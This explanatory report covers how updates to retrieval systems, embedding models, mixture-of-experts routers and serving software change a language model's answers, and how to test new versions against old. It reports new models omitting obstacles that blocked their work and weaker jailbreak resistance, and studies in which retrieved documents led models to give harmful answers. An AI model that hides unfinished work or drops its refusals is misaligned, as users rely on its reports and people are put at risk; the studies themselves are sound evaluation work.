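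The next release, in November 2026, had mixed results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The models were also less resistant at first to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, and judges that this only partly solved the problem.

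When a model does not report an obstacle, it can do more harm than an obvious failure would, because the user may rely on work that was never finished. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions to the prompt. Like the emergency change to GPT-4o's instructions, this fix was quick and did not change the model's weights. A company that builds its own product on GPT-6.2 would therefore have to write and test similar instructions itself.

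## Changing the documents or the retriever

Like the instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, changes to a retrieval system do not change the model's weights. But replacing a document, splitting the documents differently or installing a better retriever can change the model's answer to the same question, and can make a previously correct answer wrong.

### From question to answer

Before any questions arrive, the system splits the company's documents into short passages and stores them in an index, a structure built for fast searching. When a landlord asks the tax assistant which form to use for rental income, the retriever compares the question with the passages and ranks them. Some systems add a re-ranker, which is slower but reads the best candidates more closely and reorders them. The system then puts the top few passages into the prompt, and the model writes its answer.

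Retrievers compare texts in two main ways. BM25, a long-established keyword method, looks for the words of the question in each passage and gives rare words more weight. In a common version, a word that occurs in *d* of *N* passages has the weight

ln(1 + (*N* − *d* + 0.5)/(*d* + 0.5))

In a collection of a million passages, a form number that occurs in ten of them has a weight of 11.5, while a word that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. Many neural retrievers instead turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers called embeddings, and rank passages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's. They can match "rental income" with "money from letting a flat", but may treat two different form numbers as nearly the same.

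An update can change the result at every step except the last while the weights of the language model stay fixed.

| Step | Example of an update | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Splitting** | Shorter passages | A rule and its exception end up in separate passages |
| **Embedding** | A new embedding model | New questions no longer match old passages |
| **Index** | More documents | A new passage pushes out a better one |
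| **Ranking** | A new retriever or re-ranker | The right passage falls below the cut-off |
| **Prompt** | A different order of passages | The model relies on the wrong one |
| **Answer** | None | The model misreads a passage or prefers its own memory |

### What a better retriever breaks

In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) measured the effect of replacing BM25 with each of three neural retrievers: E5 and BGE, which compare embeddings, and SPLADE, which learns weights for words. They used three public collections of questions, two based on Wikipedia (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and one on finance (FiQA). They counted a question as supported if the retriever's top results included at least one passage that human judges had marked as relevant, and repeated the comparison for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 passages.

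On Natural Questions with ten passages, replacing BM25 with E5 raised the number of supported questions from 1,600 to 2,959, out of 3,452. E5 fixed 1,422 questions but broke 63 of the original 1,600, a negative flip rate of 3.9%. Every replacement raised the total in every setting but also broke some questions. The losses were largest when the system fetched only one passage, ranging from 8.6% to 37.5% of BM25's successes depending on the collection and the retriever. A developer who shortens the prompt by fetching fewer passages to save money therefore makes the next change of retriever riskier.

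Switching from keyword to neural retrieval is a bigger change than a routine version update, so these rates probably overstate the damage from an ordinary upgrade. But even small changes caused some losses. When Irankhah and Arif adjusted one BM25 setting at a time, it lost 20 and 23 of its 1,600 successes on Natural Questions, about a third as many as in the switch to E5. E5's high score on this collection may also be inflated, because its training data included Natural Questions.

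Counting a retrieval as successful when it finds a single relevant passage misses some losses, because HotpotQA questions usually need facts from more than one. By that measure, with ten passages retrieved, E5 failed on 2.4% of the questions where BM25 had succeeded. When Irankhah and Arif required all the relevant passages, that share rose to 12.3%.

When a new retriever misses a passage that the old one found, the model's answer does not always get worse. For the 156 HotpotQA questions that E5 broke, Irankhah and Arif gave a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights first BM25's passages and then E5's. The model had already answered 121 of them wrongly with BM25's passages, so retrieval tests alone overstate the number of users who would notice the change. Of the 35 it had answered correctly, it got 33 wrong with E5's passages.

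Mixing the two rankings reduces the damage. One standard method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives each passage the score

1/(60 + rank in the old list) + 1/(60 + rank in the new list)

and leaves out a term if the passage is missing from that list. On Natural Questions, this cut the questions broken by E5 from 63 to 12, but the net gain fell from 1,359 to 997. The formula suggests why. A passage that both retrievers rank 50th scores 2/110, or 0.018, and beats one that only the new retriever finds and ranks first, which scores 1/61, or 0.016. Many of the new retriever's best discoveries are passages that the old one missed, so the mixture can push them out.

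Taking passages alternately from each list breaks fewer questions. On Natural Questions, it left 32 broken questions and a net gain of 1,205. On HotpotQA, it reduced broken questions from 156 to 37 and raised the net gain from 589 to 671. Keeping all ten passages from each retriever breaks no searches, but it can double the length of the retrieved text, and the extra passages may distract the model.

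### Two versions of an embedding model

Changing the embedding model can cause much worse failures if the developer updates only half of the system. Suppose an old model represents tax as (1, 0) and weather as (0, 1), and a new model does the reverse. Each model works perfectly by itself, because it places questions about tax next to documents about tax. But if the new model encodes the questions while the index still holds the old model's embeddings, a question about tax will match documents about weather. If both models produce embeddings of the same length, the mismatch won't by itself cause a database error.

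*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) warns that even two versions of one embedding model are incompatible in practice, so a single database can't mix their vectors. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, measured the effect of mixing them on three text collections of a million items each. When a newer model encoded the queries and an older one had encoded the items, the search found only 59–72% of what it would have found if the newer model had encoded both. When a much older, simpler model had encoded the items, the figure was 21%.

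The safe solution is to encode every document again, which is slow and expensive for a large collection. Encoding 138 million documents takes more than ten hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, according to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* Other software may also depend on the embeddings. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes migrations that last months or even quarters because teams have to retrain every model that uses the embeddings.

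Vejendla proposed an adapter, a small function *g* that translates new embeddings into the old format. Training chooses *g* to minimise the average of

‖*g*(new embedding) − old embedding‖²

over documents that both models have encoded. In the tax and weather example, *g* would simply swap the two numbers. With 20,000 training pairs, Vejendla's adapters recovered 95–99% of the new model's search results on text.

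Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, because a company that does nothing still has its old model. An adapter is worth using only if it finds more relevant documents than the old model does:

adapter's recall / new model's recall > old model's recall / new model's recall

Recall here means the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten results. In one upgrade, the old model's recall was 0.834 and the new model's was 0.881, so an adapter had to keep more than 94.7% of the new model's recall to beat the old model. The best of five kinds of adapter kept 64%. Across 15 pairs of models, adapters beat the old model on only one, by at most 0.0044.

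The two studies disagree partly because they use different tests. Vejendla used documents as queries and counted the new model's results as correct. Most of Zhao and colleagues' tests used real search questions and human judgements of relevance, which are closer to what users need. Given Zhao and colleagues' results, an adapter is a poor choice unless a developer has shown that it beats the old model on the service's own questions.

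They had more success with a method that lets the old index choose 50 candidates for each question, which the new model then encodes and ranks. In the same upgrade, recall came within 0.0023 of the new model's after the system had encoded only 26% of the collection. If *K* is the number of candidates, *N* the number of documents and *m* the number of questions so far, the expected share encoded on demand is at most

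1 − (1 − *K*/*N*)ᵐ

With 50 candidates per question, a million documents and 6,980 questions, the limit on the share of documents encoded is 29.5%. The measured shares were 25–27%, because popular documents come up for many questions and need encoding only once. But the encoding added 31 to 187 milliseconds to a search when all 50 documents still needed it, and more if other encoding was already running.

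With any of these methods, a developer who wants to retire the old index eventually has to encode every document with the new model, and can only choose when. The simplest approach is to build a complete second index while the old one stays in use, test it, and then switch. Users get the improved results later, but their queries are never compared with embeddings from the wrong model. Keeping the old index for a while also lets the developer switch back.

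### Old and current documents side by side

Even a retriever that works perfectly can supply an outdated passage if the collection still contains one. For example, when the tax-free allowance changes, someone adds the new guidance, but last year's page may remain, along with an old newsletter and a saved answer to a customer. All four documents match a question about the allowance equally well.

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a large test from facts that changed in Wikipedia between June and November 2024. They gave models the current passage for each question together with other passages, and scored each response 1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if the model admitted it didn't know. With the current passage and six irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 88%. When an outdated passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, its score fell to 64% and its wrong answers rose from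 4.6% to 15.9%. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 70% to 33%. The scores fell even though the prompt gave the current date and the date of every passage, and told the models to prefer the newest information.

The order of the passages also mattered, and the best order depended on the model. Llama 3.1 70B scored 75% with the newest passages first and 51% with the oldest first, while Qwen2.5 7B scored −3% with the newest first and 44% with the oldest first. Replacing only the language model could therefore make a helpful order harmful.

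Ranking old documents lower can remove some current information along with the outdated, because many current facts are in documents that nobody has edited recently. Without an age penalty, Ouyang and colleagues' search engine put an outdated document in the top five for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. Penalising age reduced these figures to 50% and 70%. *HoH* also found that ordinary re-rankers improved the ranking of both current and outdated passages, since both are relevant to the question. *FRESCO* (2026) tests whether a re-ranker puts the latest evidence above older passages that contradict it.

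Deleting the old page is the better fix when nobody will need it again. But an assistant that helps with late tax returns still needs last year's allowance, so the system has to record which version of the rules each passage belongs to and search the version that applies. *VersionRAG* (2025) does this and reports 90% accuracy on its own test, compared with 58% for standard retrieval.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

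Removing every outdated page still leaves the old fact in the model's weights. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested what models do when a document contradicts what they learned in training. It used 450 stable facts, such as who directed a film, and put a sentence with a false answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

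The models hardly questioned what they read, which helps a developer whose collection is accurate but hurts one whose collection contains errors. They resisted more if they had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation. In that case, Claude followed the document 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Well-known facts were also harder to override. In this setting, the open model Llama 4 Maverick followed the document for 85% of obscure facts but only 54% of popular ones. An assistant that has just told a user last year's allowance might therefore repeat it, even after the retriever has found the new one.

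The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than either. The five models followed the document almost every time when told to rely only on it, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. A harmless-looking change to the standing instructions, such as inviting the assistant to "draw on your expertise", could undo an update to the documents.

A document's internal consistency may also affect whether a model follows it over its memory. Jeripity Venkata compares a 2021 experiment, in which models answered from memory 47% of the time, with a later one in which they followed the document 96% of the time. In the first, the researchers swapped a name in an existing passage and left the rest unchanged, while the later experiment used passages written to fit the new answer. The two experiments also used different models, so the passages may not explain the whole gap.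 Still, an editor who corrects the allowance on a page should also correct the worked examples that use it.

### Collections that fill with machine-written text

Some document collections change without anyone deciding to update them. A system that searches the web takes in whatever people publish, and a company's collection may come to include summaries and replies that its AI assistant wrote.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how machine-written text affects search. They took 1,000 questions with ten web pages each, and added up to 20 articles per question that a small GPT-5 model had assembled from the original pages and optimised for search engines. When these articles made up 67% of the pages, they took about 80% of the top ten search results. But the accuracy of the final answers barely changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and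 from 68.4% to 70.2% when a language model did the ranking.

Accuracy held up partly because the articles contained the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 52% for the original pages. But those answers had been copied from the human pages, so ten results that agree may all come from one source. If that source is wrong, the agreement makes the error look well supported. Yu and colleagues also tested articles with deliberately altered facts. Ranking with a language model kept nearly all of these out of the top ten, but with BM25 they filled 19% of the places and accuracy fell to 65.6%.

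In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) studied a closed loop in which a model answers a question from several web pages, turns its answer into an article, and later retrieves that article as a source. They ran 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 79.6% ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. This resembles model collapse but happens without any training.

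In each round of one run, GPT-5.2 gave ten answers to a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch. After each round, one of its own articles replaced an original source. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only a few. By the fifth round, every streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. One streamer went from half of the answers to all of them, while another who had appeared often dropped out. The surviving names varied from run to run, so the final list depended on chance as well as merit.

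A single article written by the model itself could start the collapse, because the models cited their own writing more than other sources, even after Druck and Smith accounted for quality. Without such articles, the answers did not collapse. The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of collapse, since they added no new human-written pages and two of the three designs guaranteed that the model would see its own articles. Those conditions are more realistic inside a company, where an assistant's replies may go straight into the collection it searches.

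An accuracy test would have missed most of the change in Yu and colleagues' main experiment. A developer can instead track how many independent sources the answers cite and how much repeated answers to the same open question differ. Labeling machine-written text when it enters the collection also helps, as does keeping out the assistant's own replies unless a person has checked them.

### How retrieval affects refusals

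Giving a model trusted documents to answer from can make it less safe, though many companies expect the opposite. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers much more often with the paragraphs. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

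Harmful documents explain only a small part of this. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained nothing that two automatic judges rated unsafe, and Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of the questions with safe sets. In one case, a model turned a paragraph about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on avoiding the police. In others, models added harmful details from their training, despite being instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't carry over to a task that looks like summarising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed little, giving unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without documents and 0.7% with safe ones.

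Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, replied with a more controlled test. They chose the documents themselves and compared four conditions: no documents, documents that included the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five open models gave the most harmful responses when the documents included the answer. Qwen2.5 7B gave the correct harmful answer to 16% of questions when it had no documents and to 83% when the documents included the answer.

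Harmless documents on the same topic had a much weaker effect than the Bloomberg study would suggest. Three models returned to roughly their original rate of harmful responses or went below it, and a fourth rose slightly. Only Qwen2.5 clearly became less safe. It refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given related ones, it noted that they didn't contain the method and then supplied one anyway. The later study suggests that the danger from harmless documents depends heavily on the model, but it doesn't refute the earlier result because the two studies used different questions, models and judges.

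All five models were safest when given random documents, partly because they often declined for lack of information in the documents rather than because the request was harmful. A company that tests refusals while its document collection is small could therefore see excellent results and then lose them as the collection grows. It should repeat the test after large additions and include questions whose harmful answers are in the new documents.

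### Retrieval or training for changing facts

For facts that change, direct comparisons mostly favour retrieval over training. O'Neill and colleagues' model, for example, used invented facts more reliably when they were in its prompt than when it had learned them through training. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out that even when supervised fine-tuning raises a model's score, it may have taught the model the format of the answers instead of the facts.

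But an experiment that puts the right facts in the prompt skips the hardest part, finding them. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) tested retrieval, fine-tuning and knowledge editing on real events from January 2024 to October 2025. Most methods struggled, including plain retrieval. In their data, the world's richest person changed six times over that period. Someone who asks who held the title on 20 August 2025 needs the passage that was true on that day, rather than the latest or most similar one. An edit that overwrites the old fact leaves the model unable to answer such a question.

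They improved retrieval by giving each stored fact a date and ranking it by

α × similarity + (1 − α) × e^(−Δ/τ)

where Δ is the time between the fact's date and the period in the question, τ sets how quickly relevance fades, and α balances the two parts. With α = 0.5 and τ = 30 days, a fact from the right period with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.90. One dated 60 days outside the period scores only 0.52, even with a similarity of 0.9. Unlike a penalty on age, this rule doesn't push down an old fact when the question is about the past. It still needs help with facts that stay true for a long time, such as a title someone has held since the previous year, so the system also arranges events into a timeline.

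Retrieval therefore shifts much of the work of keeping a model current from training to maintaining the documents. This usually works well for prices, rules and office holders, but poorly for knowledge spread so widely across a subject that no small set of passages contains it.

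## Updating mixture-of-experts models

Broad knowledge of a subject still has to go into a model's weights, and in many of the largest models most of the weights belong to experts. Training such a model changes the experts and usually also the router that chooses among them. If the router stops sending a question's tokens to an expert, that expert no longer contributes to the answer, even if its weights still hold everything it learned.

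### How a router chooses

Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, set out a common form of the calculation. The layer receives a list of numbers, *x*, that represents the token. The router multiplies it by a matrix of weights, *W*ᵣ, to get one score for each expert:

*s* = *xW*ᵣ

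It keeps the *K* experts with the highest scores. The weight of each selected expert is

*g*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the selected experts only. The layer's output is the weighted sum Σ *g*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*), where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i*.

Suppose four experts score 2.00, 1.02, 1.00 and −1.00, and the router picks the two with the highest scores. Experts 1 and 2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. An update then raises expert 3's score by 0.03, to 1.03, so expert 3 replaces expert 2, also with a weight of 0.27. If experts 1, 2 and 3 output 1, 4 and −4, the layer's output falls from 1.82 to −0.37. A rise of 0.01 would have changed nothing, because the scores of experts that aren't picked aren't used to calculate the output.

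In an ordinary network, a small enough change to the weights makes only a small change to the output. In a mixture-of-experts model, where two experts are nearly tied, even a tiny change can make the router swap one for the other and change the output much more. The harm from a swap depends on how different the two experts are.

Routers also tend to overuse a few experts, which wastes the capacity of the rest and slows the service, because the experts usually sit on different chips and every chip waits for the busiest. Developers therefore add load balancing. One method adds a penalty for uneven use to the training error. Another adds a bias to each expert's score, raising it for idle experts and lowering it for busy ones. In the example above, a bias of 0.03 in favour of expert 3 would have swapped the experts just as the change to the router's weights did.

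### What new text does to the router

Training on new text could damage a mixture-of-experts model. The text may overload the experts that suit it, and load balancing may then move old tokens to other experts. Experts that receive many new tokens may also lose what they learned earlier.

Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Pre-training of MoEs*, tested how serious this is. They trained four mixture-of-experts models and an ordinary one on 400 billion tokens of English web text, then on 200 billion tokens of either code or German. Each mixture-of-experts model had about 2 billion weights and used about 500 million per token, roughly as many as the ordinary model had in total. Replayed English made up 30% of the second stage for code and 40% for German. The table compares the ordinary model with the best of the mixture-of-experts models.

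| Change during the second stage | Ordinary model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss on English, after code | +0.059 | +0.046 |
| Prediction loss on English, after German | +0.066 | +0.037 |
| Accuracy on ten English tests, after code | −0.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Accuracy on ten English tests, after German | −1.7 points | −2.0 points |

The mixture-of-experts model forgot less than the ordinary model as measured by prediction loss, which Thérien and colleagues attribute to its larger total number of weights. On the English tests, however, all four mixture-of-experts models lost more accuracy than the ordinary one. They had started four to six points higher, so they had more room to fall, and they still finished ahead. Overall, the results give little reason to think that routers make forgetting much worse, provided the developer uses replay.

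Load imbalance was brief in the models that used a balancing penalty. The busiest experts' share of tokens jumped when the German text was introduced, but returned to normal within 500 of about 95,000 training steps.

Without replay, the load recovered just as well, but the model's loss on English rose by 1.055 instead of 0.037, which means its perplexity nearly tripled. An even load is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its abilities. Thérien and colleagues also compared the routers' choices on the same held-out text before and after the second stage. The choices changed most in the early layers, and they changed more in the model trained without replay. This is consistent with rerouting causing forgetting, but the experts in this model had changed too, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

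Freezing the router's weights doesn't solve the problem. The router's scores depend on its input *x* as well as its weights *W*ᵣ, and *x* comes from earlier layers that training still changes. The experts can also forget while the routing stays the same. Chu, Pai and Ma (2026), in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, froze the routers of a mixture-of-experts model and trained it on books, mathematics, code or German. It still forgot, though an ordinary model with a similar starting loss forgot 21% more on average. Replaying old text as 25% of the training data reduced forgetting by about 70% in both models, but they also learned about 6% less.

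### Load balancing during fine-tuning

By the end of pretraining, a router has learned which experts suit which tokens, and it often divides tokens among them very unevenly. Switching load balancing back on for fine-tuning pushes the router away from that pattern. *Router Prior Bias* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with plain fine-tuning and with their own method, which favours the original routing. During training, their method adds a bias to each expert's score, and the bias is larger for experts that the original router preferred on the same example. The router can still select other experts. The table shows average scores for Moonlight, an open model with 16 billion weights, after fine-tuning on 20,000 mathematics examples.

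| Fine-tuning method | Mathematics tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| With load balancing | 31.9 | 15.0 |
| With a bias towards the original routing | 45.8 | 19.5 |

A simpler method, which penalises changes to the router's weights, did almost as well across all the tests. The bias's gain over plain fine-tuning did not carry over to a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. After training on mathematics, the bias scored 57.6 and plain fine-tuning 57.0. After training on code, the bias scored 63.1 and plain fine-tuning 64.1. Load balancing came last on both, although the gap on code was too small to mean much. Leaving load balancing off is a reasonable default for fine-tuning, and a developer can easily test whether a penalty on router changes also helps.

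Lee and colleagues also found that strictly enforcing expert preferences does harm. They shuffled the preferred experts within groups that are often used together, then applied the shuffled preferences either as a bias or as a fixed rule. After mathematics training, Moonlight's overall score was 27.2 with the bias and 18.8 with the rule. This is not good evidence against freezing the router, because the rule sent every token of an answer to the same experts, which a frozen router would not do.

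### When training and serving software pick different experts

RL can disrupt routing even without new data. Developers usually use a fast serving program to generate answers and a separate training program to compute gradients. Both use the same weights but round numbers differently, so their router scores differ slightly. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of RL software, gives an example in which the serving program sends a token to experts 2 and 7, while the training program sends it to experts 2 and 8.

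Ma, Zhang and colleagues measured how often two programs running the same model chose different experts. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 48 layers and picks 8 of 128 experts in each. They used one program to answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the answers through the other. About 10% of the routers' selections differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. If the differences were independent across layers, 99.4% of tokens (1 − 0.9⁴⁸) would be affected, so the differences are somewhat concentrated in certain tokens. The KL divergence between the two programs' output probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a Qwen3 model that has 8 billion weights and does not use experts.

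These differences matter because many RL methods scale the update for each token by a ratio:

*w* = the token's probability now / its probability when the model wrote it

The ratio *w* corrects for changes in the model since it generated the answer. If a swapped expert raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, *w* is 3, even though the model has learned nothing. Over thousands of tokens, such errors add noise to training and can make it collapse.

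Updates to the weights also change the routing. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that about 10% of the experts selected for the same answer changed after each RL update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The experts that process a token in training can therefore differ from those that processed it when the model wrote the answer, a mismatch called router drift.

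Their remedy, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole answer instead of one for each token:

*w* = (the answer's probability now / its probability when written)^(1/length)

In a 10,000-token answer, a single token with a ratio of 4 raises GSPO's sequence-level ratio only to 1.00014 if every other token has a ratio of 1. The Qwen team used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

### Replaying the routing

Ma, Zhang and colleagues instead record which experts the serving program picked and make the training program use the same ones. This routing replay reuses only the choice of experts, and the training program still calculates how much weight to give each expert from its own scores. In the four-expert example, it would use experts 1 and 2 even if its own scores ranked expert 3 higher.

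The next table shows the best average score that Qwen3-30B models reached on four mathematics tests during 180 steps of GRPO. Developers often split a batch of answers into parts and update the weights after each one. The first column gives the number of updates per batch.

| Starting model and updates per batch | Without routing replay | With routing replay |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, 1 update | 62.2, collapsed at step 60 | 71.8 |
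| Base model, 1 update | 61.7, collapsed at step 105 | 70.7 |
| Fine-tuned model, 8 updates | 48.8, collapsed at step 120 | 68.1 |

None of the runs with routing replay collapsed, and replay slowed training by only about 3%. In the case with eight updates, GSPO also avoided collapse without replay. It reached 66.8 alone and 69.0 with replay. DeepSeek uses a similar method, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) calls it crucial for stable RL.

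Other results are less favourable to routing replay. *Relax* (2026) reports that it reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38% in two RL systems, but rewards followed the same course with and without it. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, ran much larger experiments on a 30-billion-weight model. With one update per batch, routing replay didn't improve results, and it didn't prevent collapse when they left out the correction for differences between the two programs. With two or more updates per batch, training stayed stable only with both routing replay and a limit on large probability changes.

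The Qwen team suggests that the runs by Ma, Zhang and colleagues were too short to show the problem, and that its own lower-precision serving program was a harder test. Both teams agree that routing replay helps when a developer makes many updates from each batch of answers.

Routing replay also has a drawback. If the current router would choose expert 3 but the training program has to use expert 2, expert 3 learns nothing from that token. In *PR2*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this problem by predicting how the router will change over the next few updates and recording the predicted experts. Their model solved 40.3% of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 28.0% with ordinary routing replay and 30.9% with GSPO. But the same base model reached 60.9% on that competition with routing replay in Ma, Zhang and colleagues' study, so PR2 may have beaten a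 weak baseline.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, drop routing replay and discard the answers with the most drift, usually 8% of them. For each layer, they calculate

drift = ½ Σ |expert's share in serving − expert's share in training|

where the sum runs over all experts and a share is the fraction of the answer's selections that go to that expert. They then average over the layers. If one token moves from expert 2 to expert 3 and another moves the opposite way, the two cancel, so the measure misses some drift.

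They tested the filter in a system that writes answers while it trains, so many answers come from slightly older versions of the model. The best scores on two competitions averaged 65.4% with the filter and 60.9% with routing replay. The filter runs also used a capped version of the per-token correction, which the routing replay runs lacked. With that correction alone, the average was 59.9%, so the filter added 5.5 points. The filter did not improve results on a set of logic puzzles.

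### Adding experts and freezing the old ones

Developers can also prevent forgetting by freezing the existing experts. For each update, they add new experts and train only those and the router. If the router still picks the same number of experts per token, the model needs hardly any more computation to answer.

Adding new experts and freezing the old ones increases the memory a model needs. A model with 128 experts per layer that gains eight with every update has twice as many after 16 updates. Freezing also preserves the old experts' mistakes along with their knowledge. If an old expert contributes to an answer that gives last year's tax-free allowance, a new expert can correct it only when the router selects the new expert and its output outweighs the old expert's.

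Freezing the old experts doesn't guarantee that the model's answers stay the same, because the router may select new experts in their place. If a fifth expert joins the four in the example and scores 1.10 on an old question, it displaces expert 2, and the answer can change even though the old experts haven't changed. Training the router to recognise new material can also change its scores for old material, since it uses the same matrix for both.

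One solution is to give each task its own router and freeze that too. *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) takes this approach with classifiers. In a test with 100 tasks, performance dropped sharply when a single router that grew with each task replaced the separate ones. That version also lacked the components that choose a router for each input, so the shared router may not explain the whole drop.

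Separate routers create a new difficulty because the system has to work out which task an input belongs to. In the same study, performance also fell significantly when a simpler method was used to identify the task. The questions users ask an assistant are harder to sort than labelled test tasks. For instance, a landlord's question about rental income after a divorce might belong to several tasks.

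*PASs-MoE* (2026) uses small LoRA matrices as experts and weights each expert by how strongly the input activates it, instead of using separate router scores. This improved the final results of a sequence of fine-tuning tasks, and restricting changes in the directions that mattered most to earlier tasks improved the results further.

### Refusals that depend on a few experts

Some research on open models suggests that refusals can depend heavily on a small share of the experts. If so, fine-tuning could weaken refusals without changing those experts, by causing the router to select other experts for harmful requests.

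The usual refusal tests after fine-tuning therefore matter even when the developer trained only the router or a few new experts. The tests need varied wording and several languages, because the router works token by token and a rephrased request may take a different path. It also helps to record which experts process a fixed set of harmful requests before and after the update. A large shift is a reason to test more closely, but it doesn't prove damage, since two different paths can produce identical output probabilities, as Jin and colleagues point out. Unchanged routing doesn't prove that a model is safe either, because the experts may have changed.

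### How batching changes the answers of an unchanged model

Users can get different answers from a model whose weights haven't changed, even if the software always picks the most probable token. This happens partly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three-digit arithmetic, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

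A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. As requests arrive and finish, the batch size changes, and the software may switch to a routine that adds the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the result. That small difference can reverse a near-tie between two words, which may change the rest of the answer. This also happens in ordinary models, but a mixture-of-experts model has many more near-ties because every router on a token's path also selects which experts to use.

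Software can keep the order of additions the same for every batch size, but Zheng, Lin and colleagues note that operators often turn this option off to serve more requests. Some mixture-of-experts systems also limit how many tokens each expert can accept and skip the expert for any tokens over the limit, so other users' requests can directly affect an answer.

Changing the chips, the numerical precision or the serving program is an update, even if the checkpoint stays the same. A developer who tests a checkpoint only in the training program is testing a slightly different model from the one users will get. Before attributing a changed answer to new weights, the developer should run the old version several times on the same input under normal load to see how often its answers differ.

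## Testing a new version against the old one

Once a developer knows how much the old version's answers vary from run to run, they can compare the old and new versions fairly. They freeze both versions, run them on the same cases and count how many cases the update fixed and how many it broke. They then check whether the difference could be due to chance, sort the broken cases by kind and decide whether to release the update.

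### Setting up the comparison

Freezing a version means keeping everything that can change its answers the same: the checkpoint, the prompt, the documents and their index, the retriever, the serving software, and settings such as the temperature. The grading has to stay the same too. If a language model grades the answers and its supplier updates it between the two runs, the scores can change even when the answers don't.

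Sheng and Lu excluded answers that reached the length limit, because a program or proof that stops halfway counts as wrong whatever the model would have written next. This makes sense in a study of what models can do, but if a new version writes longer answers that the service will cut off, a developer should count them as broken because users will lose them.

When answers can be better or worse rather than simply right or wrong, *MUSCLE* scores each one by its similarity to a reference answer and subtracts the old version's score from the new version's. A negative difference counts as a broken case, although very small differences may mean nothing. *MUSCLE* also counts questions that both versions get wrong in different ways, since people may have learned to work around the old mistake.

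### Testing whether the difference is due to chance

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the update fixed 100 answers and broke 60. On the other 840 questions, both versions were right or both were wrong, so those questions can't show which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the 160 that changed. If the two versions were equally good, each changed answer would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

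(fixed − broken)² / (fixed + broken) = 40² / 160 = 10

If the two versions were equally good, a value this high would occur only about 0.2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.002). Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does. That gives 39²/160, or about 9.5, and *p* is still about 0.002.

When few answers change, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a new method fixes eight of 20 problems and breaks one. The chance that nine coin tosses split at least this unevenly is 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or about 0.04.

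The test depends on knowing which answers changed. A developer who kept only the two averages, 80% and 84%, would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions, and *p* would be about 0.02, ten times higher than in the paired test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, notes that pairing is more powerful because it controls for the difficulty of each question.

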